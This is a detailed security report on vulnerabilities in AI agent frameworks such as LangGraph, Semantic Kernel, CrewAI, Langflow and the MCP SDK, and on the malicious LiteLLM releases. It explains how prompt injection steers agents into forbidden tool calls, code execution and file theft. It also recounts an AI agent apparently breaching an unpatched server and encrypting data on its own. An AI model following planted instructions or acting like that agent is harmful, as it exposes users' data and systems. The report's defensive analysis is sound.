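Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion in August about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. In LangGraph, they replaced the model with a script that made calls outside the agent's task, and the framework executed them. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they inspected the code that runs tools. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells authorization software for agents, so they have an interest in the finding, but Mellafe Zuvic's audit independently supports it for LangGraph.

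They also point out that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system. LangChain's security policy tells developers to give an application only the permissions it needs, and suggests using read-only credentials and running the application in a container. A developer who gives an agent broad access and adds no checks has therefore made an application-level mistake, although the default makes that mistake easy. A framework can't know which customer a refund belongs to, but it could refuse to run a sensitive tool until the developer has supplied an authorization rule for it.

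The choice of model also affects the results. OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in 2024 as a small, cheap model, and it is far easier to mislead than the best current ones. Mellafe Zuvic reports a comparison of 27 models in which gpt-4o-mini attempted the forbidden action in every trial of an attack disguised as part of the task, while the 15 flagship models did so in 19% of trials on average. A newer model would probably have resisted more of the malicious instructions in the twelve tests, and perhaps some of the false memories.

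Lazer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the frameworks caused the results of the first two tests. Outside the memory tests, they report only one outcome for each combination of framework and attack type. It would therefore be a mistake to choose AutoGen just because its agent left the protected file alone.

A better model would make the missing checks matter less often, but it wouldn't add them. Dantuluri and Sundi's script shows this most clearly, because LangGraph ran the forbidden calls with no model involved. The framework itself would have a bug if it skipped a check that a developer had set up or applied that check to the wrong user. In the twelve tests, the approval step, the folder limits and the delegation checks all worked when the researchers turned them on.

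## Published vulnerabilities: mixed-up users and misplaced trust in model output

In the twelve authorization tests, most breaches happened because nobody had added a check. The vulnerabilities below are mostly defects in the frameworks' own code, and nearly all have an official advisory. In some, the framework gave one user's data to another, and in others it trusted data that a model or an outsider could influence.

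### One user's data in another user's session

Agno is an open-source framework for single agents and teams. When an application starts a run, it can pass along session state, such as the user's name or the contents of a shopping cart. As NVD's *CVE-2025-64168* (2025) describes, versions from 2.0.0 to just before 2.2.2 could attach this state to the wrong session when many runs were in progress at once. (NVD is the US government's vulnerability database.)

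The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which overlapping operations run. For example, two runs might use the same variable, and the second could overwrite the first's data before the first has finished with it. Agno also saved the misplaced state, so the wrong data could remain after traffic dropped.

A support agent might have asked a user about another customer's order, but a developer who repeated the conversation with no other users active would probably have seen a normal answer.

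NVD hasn't scored the flaw, but INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 7.1 out of 10 (high) in *CVE-2025-64168* (2025). In its advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-vw84-hprm-cxmm* (2025) reproduces, Agno recommends upgrading to version 2.2.2 and doesn't ask developers to change their applications.

A similar mix-up affected the official TypeScript development kit (SDK) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that lets servers offer tools to agents. A client on the agent's side numbers each request, and the server puts the same number on its response so the client can match them. Inside the server, an object called a transport sends and receives these messages over the network.

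Request numbers are unique only within one client. The SDK's standard client counts up from 0, so two clients will often use the same numbers. This is harmless if each client has its own transport, but some developers created one transport for all clients, mostly in "stateless" servers, which keep no record of a client between requests. According to GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), the transport recorded which connection was waiting on each request number, and a new request replaced any entry with the same number.

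Suppose that Ana's client asks for her invoices while Ben's asks for the weather, and both have reached request number 5:

| Moment | What happens | Connection listed for request 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's client sends request 5, asking for her invoices | Ana's |
| 2 | Ben's client sends request 5, asking for the weather | Ben's |
| 3 | The server finishes looking up Ana's invoices | Ben's |
| 4 | The transport sends Ana's invoices to Ben | Ben's |

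Ben's client accepts the response because it has the right number, while Ana's client keeps waiting for it. If Ben's agent puts the invoices into its context, the model may treat them as the result of the weather lookup, and Ben will see a strange answer even though the model worked correctly.

A developer who tests the server with only one client will never see this fault. A single client doesn't reuse a request number while a request is open, so nothing replaces its entries, and GCVE lists single-client setups as unaffected. Two clients that take turns don't trigger the fault either, because the server answers the first before the second sends its request. To catch it, a test needs two clients that use the same request number and expect different answers, and it should hold the first tool call until the second request has arrived. Otherwise the requests may not overlap, and the test could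 pass many times before it fails.

The same CVE also covers cases where developers gave each client its own transport but connected all the transports to a single server object. That object stored only the most recent transport, so progress updates and questions that a tool sends the user while it runs could go to the wrong client. Messages that the server sent without a request always went to the client that had connected last.

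The advisory is inconsistent about whether final results were safe in this setup. It first states that the server routes them correctly, but then describes a case in which the response is misrouted and the client that requested it times out. Its checklist still treats some shared servers as safe if their tools only return results. Developers would be wiser to ignore this exception and avoid sharing server objects between clients.

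OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), a record in an open vulnerability database, gives the flaw a score of 7.1 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. Version 1.26.0 raises an error when a developer tries to connect a server object that already has a transport, or when a transport in stateless mode receives a second request. This prevents Ben from getting Ana's invoices, but a server that shares objects stops working until its developer changes the code to create new ones for each request or session.

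### Model output that the framework trusted

The malicious instructions in the authorization tests were examples of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads. If the model follows them, the attacker can influence its output, including the arguments of its tool calls. The damage depends largely on what the framework does with that output.

#### LangChain

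LangChain's serialization functions mark LangChain objects with a reserved key. When an application loads the data, LangChain rebuilds an object if it finds this key and otherwise reads plain data.

Ordinary data could contain the same key. The saving functions should have escaped it, altering it so that the loading function would treat it as plain data, but they didn't. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) explains that LangChain could therefore treat user-controlled data as one of its own objects.

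LangChain's JavaScript version had the same weakness. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025), an attacker could use it to read secrets from environment variables, settings outside the program where developers often keep passwords and access keys. This worked only if the application had enabled loading secrets from environment variables. The attacker could also make LangChain create certain objects and choose their settings, and these objects might contact a website or change a file.

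Even an application that refused to load files from outsiders could be at risk. Some fields of a model's response could contain the false object, and prompt injection could influence those fields. The application might save the response to a file, load it later and trust it because it had written the file itself.

The Python flaw has a severity score of 9.3, and LangChain fixed it in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The JavaScript flaw scores 8.6, with fixes in versions 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 of the core package.

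#### Semantic Kernel

Microsoft found two critical flaws in its Semantic Kernel. One of them, CVE-2026-26030, affected the Python package before version 1.39.4. In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent for hotels in Paris, and the model passes the city's name to a search tool. Semantic Kernel inserted that name into a short piece of Python code that filtered the hotels, and then ran the code. If an attacker got the model to supply code instead of a city name, Semantic Kernel could run the attacker's code on the computer that hosted the agent.

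Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this danger and added a check that rejected a list of dangerous terms, but the list was incomplete. The repaired version instead accepts only a short list of harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic. This is safer because it also rejects attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

The flaw exposed only agents that used Semantic Kernel's in-memory store for searchable data with the search tool's default settings, and only if an attacker could influence what the agent read. But a developer who kept the defaults had no particular reason to suspect that a search for a city would run code.

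CVE-2026-25592 affected a plugin in the .NET version before 1.71.0. The plugin runs an agent's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, where the code can't touch the computer that runs the agent. Helper functions on that computer move files in and out of the sandbox. The developers had accidentally labeled the download function as a tool for the model, so the model could choose where on the computer to save a file, and no code checked the location. An attacker could use this to place a harmful program outside the sandbox and eventually get it to run.

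In both Python and .NET, the upload function accepted any path on the computer, so an injected instruction could copy private files into the sandbox.

An ordinary test would have missed the mistake because the download function worked correctly, but a test that listed every tool available to the model would have exposed it. The Semantic Kernel team fixed the mistake by removing the label, so only the developer's own code can now call the function. The team also added a check on where downloads can go and optional protections for uploads.

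#### AutoGen Studio

In June, Microsoft reported a flaw in AutoGen Studio, a web interface for trying out teams of AutoGen agents. A development version could start MCP servers on request. It accepted requests from the same computer without a login and ran whatever program the request named.

Accepting only local requests is a reasonable defense against a malicious page in the developer's own browser, because the browser labels each request with the site it comes from. It doesn't work against a malicious page opened by an agent that browses the web on the same computer. Such a page could send a request that AutoGen Studio treated as local, and start programs under the developer's account. The maintainers changed AutoGen Studio to keep the startup settings on the server instead of reading them from the request, and to require the normal login.

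The main difference from the Semantic Kernel flaws is that, according to Microsoft, the vulnerable feature never reached a PyPI release. It could have affected only people who built AutoGen Studio from the main development branch before the fix. Microsoft checked all 55 Python files in the current PyPI package, version 0.4.2.2, and found none of the relevant code. Elsewhere in the same report, Microsoft describes the faulty login rule as part of the PyPI version, which conflicts with the search result. But the rule alone wouldn't expose anyone, because the attack also needs the feature that starts the servers.

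### Saved agent state and lost sandboxes

LangGraph saves checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state, so the agent can resume after an interruption. Developers can keep many types of Python objects in this state, and LangGraph rebuilds them when it loads a checkpoint. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) describes a flaw in this step. An attacker who tampered with a checkpoint could make LangGraph rebuild objects that the developer never intended, which could run the attacker's code.

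According to the advisory, the attacker must already be able to change the saved data, for example after breaking into the database. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) therefore lists a moderate score of 6.8. But *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes a way around this requirement. LangGraph's storage component for SQLite, a small database program, had another flaw (CVE-2025-67644): it put search terms into a database query without handling them safely. If an application let users choose these terms when searching an agent's history, an attacker could make the query return a fake checkpoint. LangGraph would then load it as if it were real, although nobody had changed the database.

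This attack worked only against teams that ran LangGraph themselves, used the SQLite component and exposed this kind of search. A similar query flaw affected the component for Redis, another database. LangChain's managed service used PostgreSQL and wasn't vulnerable. Porat reported the problems on November 19, 2025, and LangChain released a fix for the SQLite query three weeks later, which was enough to stop the attack. A fix for the flaw in loading checkpoints followed on March 5, 2026.

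LangGraph has needed several repairs of this kind:

- Docker's *CVE-2025-64439* describes an earlier flaw in loading checkpoints saved as JSON, which version 3.0 of the checkpoint package fixed.
- Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-27794* describes one in the cache, which stores results for reuse and is off by default. Version 4.0.0 fixed it.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes another JSON flaw, which LangChain disclosed in June. OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) lists versions up to 4.1.0 as affected.

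All these flaws come from rebuilding objects from saved data. LangGraph could avoid most of the danger by accepting only plain values such as text and numbers, but developers would then have to convert their own objects each time. Porat notes that LangChain has continued to work on this part of the code.

Microsoft Agent Framework had a related problem that also crossed between users. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026) describes it based on press coverage of an August talk by Porat and Shahar Tal at the Black Hat security conference. One user's injected text could put harmful data into a checkpoint. When another user rewound a session and the framework loaded that checkpoint, the attacker's code could run on the server. Microsoft told the press that it had hardened the framework, and it paid the researchers $10,000. Microsoft didn't issue a CVE, so no official advisory confirms the details.

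In this case, the framework itself saved the harmful data during normal use, so the attacker didn't need to break into a database or find a second flaw. This weakens the argument that saved state is safe as long as outsiders can't write to the database.

CrewAI's best-documented problem of 2026 involves Code Interpreter, a tool that lets agents write and run code. The tool can use Docker, a program that runs code in an isolated container. OSV's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) reports that CrewAI didn't properly check that Docker was still running. If Docker wasn't running, CrewAI switched to a weaker sandbox that an attacker could use to run harmful code. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

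The switch is dangerous partly because the agent continues to write code and get results, so its developer may not notice that the protection has changed. A crash would have been much safer because the developer would have been more likely to notice it.

This is one of four CrewAI flaws in a note from CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. CERT/CC traces CVE-2026-2275 to the Code Interpreter tool and blames the other three, including this one, on poor default settings. One of the three, according to SecurityWeek, let search tools fetch content from a company's internal services because CrewAI didn't properly check web addresses. Another let an attacker read files on the computer. An attacker could use prompt injection to combine the flaws.

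In the note, Cullen (2026) lists a possible change that would make CrewAI "fail closed", meaning it would refuse to run code when Docker is missing. CERT/CC notified CrewAI on January 5, but CrewAI still had no complete patch for all four flaws when Cullen wrote the note. Cullen advised that, until a patch arrived, users should disable code execution wherever possible and monitor whether Docker was available.

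### Framework bug or misuse?

Sharing one MCP transport among many clients was a developer's mistake. The advisory refers to servers "incorrectly reusing instances", and servers that created new objects for each request were never affected. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, misuse of a framework's functions is an application-level bug.

Framework maintainers also can't prevent every mistake, and they sometimes warn developers about the risks. In its documentation, Microsoft describes AutoGen Studio as a prototype for developers to experiment with, and it warns Agent Framework users about reused executor objects. Developers who read such a warning and ignore it are responsible for much of what goes wrong as a result.

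But the MCP SDK accepted a shared transport without giving a warning, and it worked correctly in single-user tests. To see the danger, a developer would have had to know how the transport tracked request numbers, and people use an SDK so that they don't have to know this. The SDK could have detected the problem more easily. Version 1.26.0 only has to check whether the server is already connected, or whether a stateless transport has already handled a request, and earlier versions could have done the same.

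The new errors also break stateless servers with a single client, which could reuse a transport harmlessly before the upgrade but now fail on the second request. The change still seems justified, because the SDK has no way to detect whether a server will get a second client later, and a developer can fix an error much more easily than a leak.

It helps to compare what exposed an application with what changes after the upgrade:

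| Flaw | What exposed the application | What happens after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Agno's session state | Passing session state under heavy load | The state stays in the right session |
| Shared MCP objects | Using one server or transport for several clients | The SDK raises an error until the developer changes the code |
| LangChain's serialization | Saving and reloading data that an outsider could influence | LangChain keeps it as plain data |
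| Semantic Kernel's search | Using the in-memory store with default settings | The filter rejects unsafe code |
| Semantic Kernel's downloads | Giving an agent the plugin for running Python | The model can no longer call the download function |
| LangGraph's history search | Letting users choose the search terms | LangGraph handles the terms safely |

Agno's flaw is the clearest framework bug, since developers were using the feature as intended and only had to upgrade. Microsoft likewise tells Semantic Kernel users that they don't need to rewrite their agents. With MCP, the framework and the application both had to change, so it is reasonable to blame both. The flaw in LangGraph's history search is closer to misuse than the table suggests, because an application that accepts search terms from strangers should normally check them. But a storage library should also handle such terms safely,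 and protecting against this type of query flaw has been standard practice for decades.

Microsoft discusses the Semantic Kernel flaws under the heading "Not bugs, but developed by design", arguing that the model worked as intended and that the weaknesses were in the design of the agent and its tools. The model did work as intended, but the heading describes the framework poorly, because Microsoft also acknowledges that the download function became a tool by accident.

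A model that reliably ignored planted instructions would have made the Semantic Kernel flaws much harder to exploit. It would not have affected the mix-ups in Agno and the MCP SDK or the attack on LangGraph through SQLite, because none of these depended on what the model wrote. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. This is good advice, but developers can follow it only for tools they know about.

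### What CVE counts cannot show

CVE counts are an unreliable way for developers to choose between frameworks. A flaw gets a CVE only after somebody finds and reports it, so a framework that no security researcher has examined may have none.

A few researchers can considerably change how many vulnerabilities are published for a framework. Porat reported both the CrewAI and LangGraph flaws, and with Tal presented eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks at Black Hat. Porat also describes a surge of interest in LangGraph's security in November and December 2025, when other people independently found two of the same flaws. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, so it is an obvious place to look. Its list of CVEs is probably longer than it would be if researchers had spent that time on a little-known rival instead.

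Still, the list includes several flaws in how LangGraph rebuilds saved objects, which suggest a weakness in the design regardless of why researchers looked there. These related flaws are a better reason for caution than the total number of vulnerabilities listed.

CVEs are also assigned unevenly. The MCP advisory puts two distinct faults under one CVE, while LangChain's serialization flaw has one CVE for Python and another for JavaScript. Some flaws have no CVE, so comparing the frameworks by their CVEs would miss them. *The Runtime Is the Bug* reports that Microsoft issued no CVE for the checkpoint flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework because the framework wasn't generally available when the researchers reported the flaw. A flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit also had no CVE as of August 6. Google reportedly disputed it at first, but later made changes and paid a reward.

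Severity scores don't solve the problem, because each rates a single flaw under certain assumptions. The 6.8 for LangGraph's checkpoint flaw is based on an attacker who already has extensive access, but the attack that combined it with the SQLite flaw didn't require that access. The 9.8 for CrewAI is based on an attacker with no special access, but it can't account for how many CrewAI agents run code at all. An agent that can't run code might be in much less danger than the score suggests.

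Even the basic facts can differ between databases or within a single record. GCVE's *GHSA-g48c-2wqr-h844* (2026) gives 1.0.10 as the LangGraph version that fixed the checkpoint flaw, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) states that there is no known public patch. OSV's record of LangChain's Python flaw names 1.2.5 as a fixed version but also lists versions 1.2.5 to 1.2.7 of `langchain-core` as affected. A scanner that relied on these records could keep warning a developer who had already upgraded. The developer should check such a warning against the project's own advisory before acting on it.

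A CVE is also not evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw. According to *The Runtime Is the Bug*, GitHub's advisory for the LangGraph checkpoint flaw records no known attacks, but attackers have exploited flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building agents.

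## Attacks on Langflow installations

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents visually. Users place boxes on a canvas for components such as a model, a prompt and a database, and draw lines between them to show where data should go. Langflow then runs the result. Users can also write their own components in Python. According to The Stack, DataStax bought the company behind Langflow in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in early 2025. The project has more than 150,000 stars on GitHub.

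Langflow runs as a web server, whereas most of the frameworks above are libraries used inside other applications. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity list twelve Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. All but one were added to the list in 2026.

### What a Langflow server holds

Agents need credentials, such as a model provider key, a database password or a cloud service login. Anyone who takes over a Langflow server can get the credentials it stores and use them elsewhere to read company data or run models at the owner's expense.

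Langflow servers are also easy to reach. Reiter and colleagues at the security company VulnCheck point out that Langflow lets outsiders try an agent through a shared web page, which encourages people to put the server on the internet. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, notes in The Stack that Langflow ships with login disabled. Teams often set up such tools for a demonstration, and he says "nobody owns patching them".

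A break-in may not affect the agents at all. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* points out that nothing crashes when someone copies a key. But an intruder with administrator rights could edit an agent's instructions, and its users would probably blame the model for the odd answers. The attackers VulnCheck watched wanted credentials and computing power instead.

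### Five flaws and their dates

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to deal with them. VulnCheck keeps a longer list. In the table, the date after "by" is when one of these lists added the flaw, so the first attack may have come earlier.

| Flaw | Type | Disclosed | Fixed in | First reported attack | Added to CISA's list |
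|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Missing login check, code injection | April 7, 2025 | 1.3.0 | By April 12, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Code injection | January 9, 2026 | No confirmed version | August 29, 2026 | Not as of September 1 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Path traversal | March 20, 2026 | 1.7.1 | By August 11, 2026 | Not as of August 27 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Open login, code injection | July 2, 2026 | 1.10.1 | By August 4, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
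| CVE-2026-19286 | Missing security check, code injection | August 24, 2026 | 1.11.2 | None reported | Not as of August 27 |

Code injection lets an attacker run code of their choice on the server. Path traversal lets a request for a file in a permitted folder reach a file outside it.

CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-9198 all involve the same function, which checks the Python code of a user's component and ran code as part of that check. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), the official record, classifies the 2025 flaw as a missing login check. But requiring a login gives little protection if the server logs everyone in. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) explains that, until version 1.10.1, a default installation gave anyone who could reach it over the network administrator rights, which were enough to use the code check. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass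 and Code Validation* (2026), the official record of this flaw, appeared 15 days after IBM's bulletin.

The records for CVE-2026-0768 are less helpful. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) shows that this Trend Micro program for reporting vulnerabilities told Langflow about the flaw in July 2025. The program asked for an update in September and for the fix in October, then published its advisory in January 2026 without a fix.

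Langflow versions after 1.4.2 may also be vulnerable. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* describes all versions up to 1.4.2 as affected, but the official record, MITRE's *Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), lists only 1.4.2 as affected and the status of all others as unknown. Holm Security reports that Langflow strengthened the code check in versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, both released on September 1, but hasn't confirmed that this fixes the flaw.

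CVE-2026-19286 affects delegation through Langflow's agent-to-agent endpoint, an address where outside agents can send tasks to a Langflow agent. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* of August 24, Langflow's other public routes had a guard against outsiders running code, but this one didn't. The flaw exposed only servers that had turned the feature on and published an agent without a login. The checks missing in the twelve authorization tests were mostly the application developer's responsibility, but this is a framework-level bug because Langflow's developers had written the check and left it out of one route.

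Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that IBM disclosed four more flaws on October 28. Two have severity scores of 9.8, and attackers can exploit both without an account. These two affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, so someone who had upgraded to 1.12.0 in September had to upgrade again eight weeks later, to 1.13.0. A third flaw lets a logged-in user make Langflow's built-in AI assistant write and submit components that contain operating system commands.

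### Attempts and successful intrusions

CrowdSec, a security company, collects reports of suspicious traffic from its users' machines. Its *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) found that requests matching the pattern of an attack on that flaw came from 275 internet addresses between August 19 and 31, about five months after the advisory and the fix.

There were probably far fewer than 275 attackers. CrowdSec had details on 251 addresses for the 30 days to August 31, and 157 of them belonged to Amazon's data centers in Dublin, where one person can rent many machines. The attempts also came in a short burst. CrowdSec recorded 457 reports through August 30, including 127 on August 28, and only 17 on the last day.

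CrowdSec says it can't confirm whether any attempt succeeded. Its figures come from a sample of machines, 42% of them in France, which reflects where CrowdSec can see traffic rather than where people use Langflow. The attacks may also have begun before August 19. VulnCheck had listed the flaw as exploited on August 11, and CrowdSec had no detection rule for it until August 3, so CrowdSec could have missed attempts in the spring.

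The drop in traffic isn't very reassuring either, because this flaw can reveal the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone who has the key can create a valid administrator login, and installing the fix doesn't replace a stolen key. Langflow's advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-ph9w-r52h-28p7* (2026) reproduces, strongly recommends changing the key unless the operator can rule out exposure.

VulnCheck puts real, vulnerable copies of Langflow online as decoys to attract attackers. Unlike CrowdSec's sensors, these decoys can record successful break-ins, but only those into the decoys themselves. Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts using three of the flaws. SecurityWeek repeats this as "more than 15,000 attacks successfully exploiting Langflow instances", which a reader could easily take to mean thousands of victims.

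The first attacks on CVE-2026-0768 also look smaller on closer inspection. VulnCheck counted more than 360 attempts by September 1, but Holm Security reports that they came from only about 20 addresses and all hit decoys in Britain. *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the attackers looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys, among others.

Decoys are more useful for learning what intruders do after they get in. VulnCheck put one online on May 12, running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login. An attacker had control of it by May 20 and ran a program to collect credentials ten days later. In April 2026, an attacker exploited CVE-2025-3248 on another decoy, a year after the flaw was fixed. This attacker later mined cryptocurrency, turned off the audit log and used the decoy to search for other targets.

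There is less public evidence about real users' servers. The Stack reports that attackers have used two other flaws, CVE-2026-33017 and CVE-2025-34291, to breach Langflow installations, but does not say how many. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page that tracks discussion of the flaw, collects posts about a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig documented. According to the posts, an AI agent got in through an unpatched Langflow server and encrypted data without a person directing it. If the posts are accurate, this attack succeeded more than a year after the fix.

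### The time between fix and attack

Three more of the exploited flaws help show how long operators had to upgrade. The table gives the first date when both a public notice and a stable release with the fix were available.

| Flaw | Notice and fix available | First reported attack | Time to upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 7, 2025 | By April 12, 2025 | 5 days at most |
| CVE-2025-34291 | December 2025 | January 23, 2026 | 3 to 8 weeks |
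| CVE-2026-33017 | April 14, 2026 | March 2026 | None |
| CVE-2026-5027 | April 14, 2026 | May 20, 2026 | 36 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | July 2, 2026 | By August 4, 2026 | 33 days at most |
| CVE-2026-33497 | March 20, 2026 | By August 11, 2026 | 144 days at most |
| CVE-2026-0768 | September 1, 2026, unconfirmed | August 29, 2026 | None |

The dates for CVE-2025-34291 come from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) and CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild*.

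Upgrading to a stable release couldn't have prevented the first attacks on two of the seven flaws. VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* reports that attempts to exploit CVE-2026-33017 began less than a day after the advisory. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* reports that the fix was in a development build at that point. Version 1.9.0, the stable release with the fix, came out about four weeks later. Until then, operators' best protection was to keep the server off the public internet.

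Langflow's maintainers were also slow to respond to CVE-2026-5027. Tenable, the security company that discovered it, tried to contact them three times in January and February before publishing the flaw in late March, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

Upgrading quickly would have helped with most of the others. For four of the seven flaws, an operator who installed each fix within three weeks would have done so before the first reported attacks, but three weeks would have been too slow for CVE-2025-3248.

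These intervals depend on when somebody noticed an attack, so the true ones could be shorter. CISA sometimes adds a vulnerability to its list even later. It added CVE-2025-34291 nearly four months after CrowdSec first saw attacks, and CVE-2026-0770 five months after VulnCheck listed it. However, CISA added CVE-2026-9198 on the same day as VulnCheck, and Falcon Internet's *CVE-2026-9198* reports that federal agencies had only three days to act.

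Operators also got contradictory advice about CVE-2026-0770. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* told them to install an available update, while AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* stated that there was no patch as of July 27.

Attackers keep trying to exploit old flaws long after they are fixed. In a September 2026 post included on Intruder's page, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, reported 3,968 connection attempts using CVE-2025-3248. Posts from November 9, 19 months after the fix, describe another attack through the same flaw, on a VulnCheck decoy. It came from an address that Microsoft had linked to an AI agent that searches for leaked credentials.

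### How many servers stayed unpatched

Attackers are still interested in an old flaw, which suggests that some servers still have it, but scanning takes so little effort that even a few would make it worthwhile. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 7,000 exposed Langflow servers, according to The Stack, but that includes servers that people had already upgraded. Reiter and colleagues found "hundreds" that were still online and vulnerable, with more in the United States than in any other country.

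The two counts can't reliably show what share of servers were unpatched, because the companies counted at different times and VulnCheck doesn't specify which flaws made a server vulnerable in its count. A server can also disappear from a scan because its owner turned it off or moved it behind a firewall. Sherlock notes that these installations come and go as individual developers need them. The public figures therefore show that hundreds of servers remained at risk, but not how quickly Langflow's users upgrade.

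### Servers and libraries

The Langflow attacks are most relevant to other agent-building tools that run as servers and store credentials. According to Sherlock, teams have set up Flowise, n8n and Dify in the same careless way. An attacker can search the internet for such a tool and send the same request to every copy they find.

This is much harder with a library such as LangChain or CrewAI, which has no network address of its own. An attacker has to reach the flaw through an application, and each application handles requests differently. The attack on LangGraph's saved state, for example, worked only if an application let users choose the search terms for an agent's history. The number of attacks on Langflow is therefore a poor measure of the risk to an application built on LangGraph.

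Slow upgrades are a problem for both Langflow servers and libraries, and possibly a worse one for libraries. Someone who runs a Langflow server knows it is there, but a company may not know which of its applications contain a certain library. A vendored copy also stays vulnerable until its owner applies the fix by hand.

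## Malicious releases of LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework

Upgrading promptly protected Langflow users from most of the attacks on it, but in March and November 2026, users who installed the newest version of LiteLLM or Microsoft Agent Framework got malware. Attackers had published malicious releases of both packages on PyPI under the projects' own names.

### How a malicious release differs from a bug

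The harmful code in a malicious release may not appear in the project's public repository, where anyone can look up an ordinary framework bug and the maintainers fix it. PyPI distributes uploaded files, which don't have to match the repository. An attacker with a project's publishing credentials can add code to a copy of the real package and upload it as the next version.

A developer who investigates will then find nothing wrong in the repository or in their own application. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, presents this mismatch between source code and distributed packages as the main lesson of the LiteLLM attack. Finding the malicious code requires opening the published file.

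A malicious release also needs a different remedy from a bug. The next release usually fixes a bug, but here the safe release was the previous one, and going back to it didn't undo the theft of passwords. A malicious release may not make the agent fail, either. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), the malicious Microsoft releases still installed the genuine core of the framework, so applications kept working normally.

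Most malware on PyPI is easier to avoid than these releases were. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers usually publish it as a new package, often with a name similar to a popular one, and hope that people install it by mistake. These releases had the correct package names, so checking the spelling wouldn't have helped.

### How attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials

LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers can build it into an application or run it as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from several applications. Either way, the computer running it often holds access keys for several model providers, much as a Langflow server does.

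The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system, the servers that automatically test and publish new versions. An attacker had already taken over Trivy by abusing an automated workflow in its GitHub repository (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*).

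In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that let the Trivy compromise become an attack on LiteLLM's users. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it could pick up the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held the passwords and tokens for publishing LiteLLM as fixed values that any step could read, including the Trivy scan, which didn't need them.

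The published accounts agree that the attackers got in through Trivy, but differ on where the Trivy scan ran. Dholakia and Jaff place it on CircleCI, a commercial build service. In a note included in OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), Google's open-source security team places it in a GitHub workflow. LiteLLM's developers know their own build system best, so their version is more likely to be right, although they present it as their "present understanding".

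It is also unclear how much else the attackers controlled. PyPI attributes the malicious releases to an exposed API token, a credential that lets a program publish without a person logging in. LiteLLM's first statement, *Security Update* (2026), suggested that the attackers might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Someone also used the project owner's GitHub account to close a public report about the malware, which a PyPI token alone wouldn't allow. If the attackers did this, they also had access to GitHub, but LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main branch of its repository.

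### March 24

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code presumably ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and added a second trigger that ran the malware whenever Python started.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys people use to log in to servers, and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but didn't belong to the project. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that if the malware was running in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run programs together), it also tried to install a backdoor on every machine. Uninstalling LiteLLM wouldn't have removed that backdoor.

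FutureSearch, which sells AI research agents, discovered the attack because of a bug in the malware. The malware in version 1.82.8 started a second copy of Python, which also ran the malware at startup and started another, until the growing number of copies crashed an engineer's computer. Without this bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

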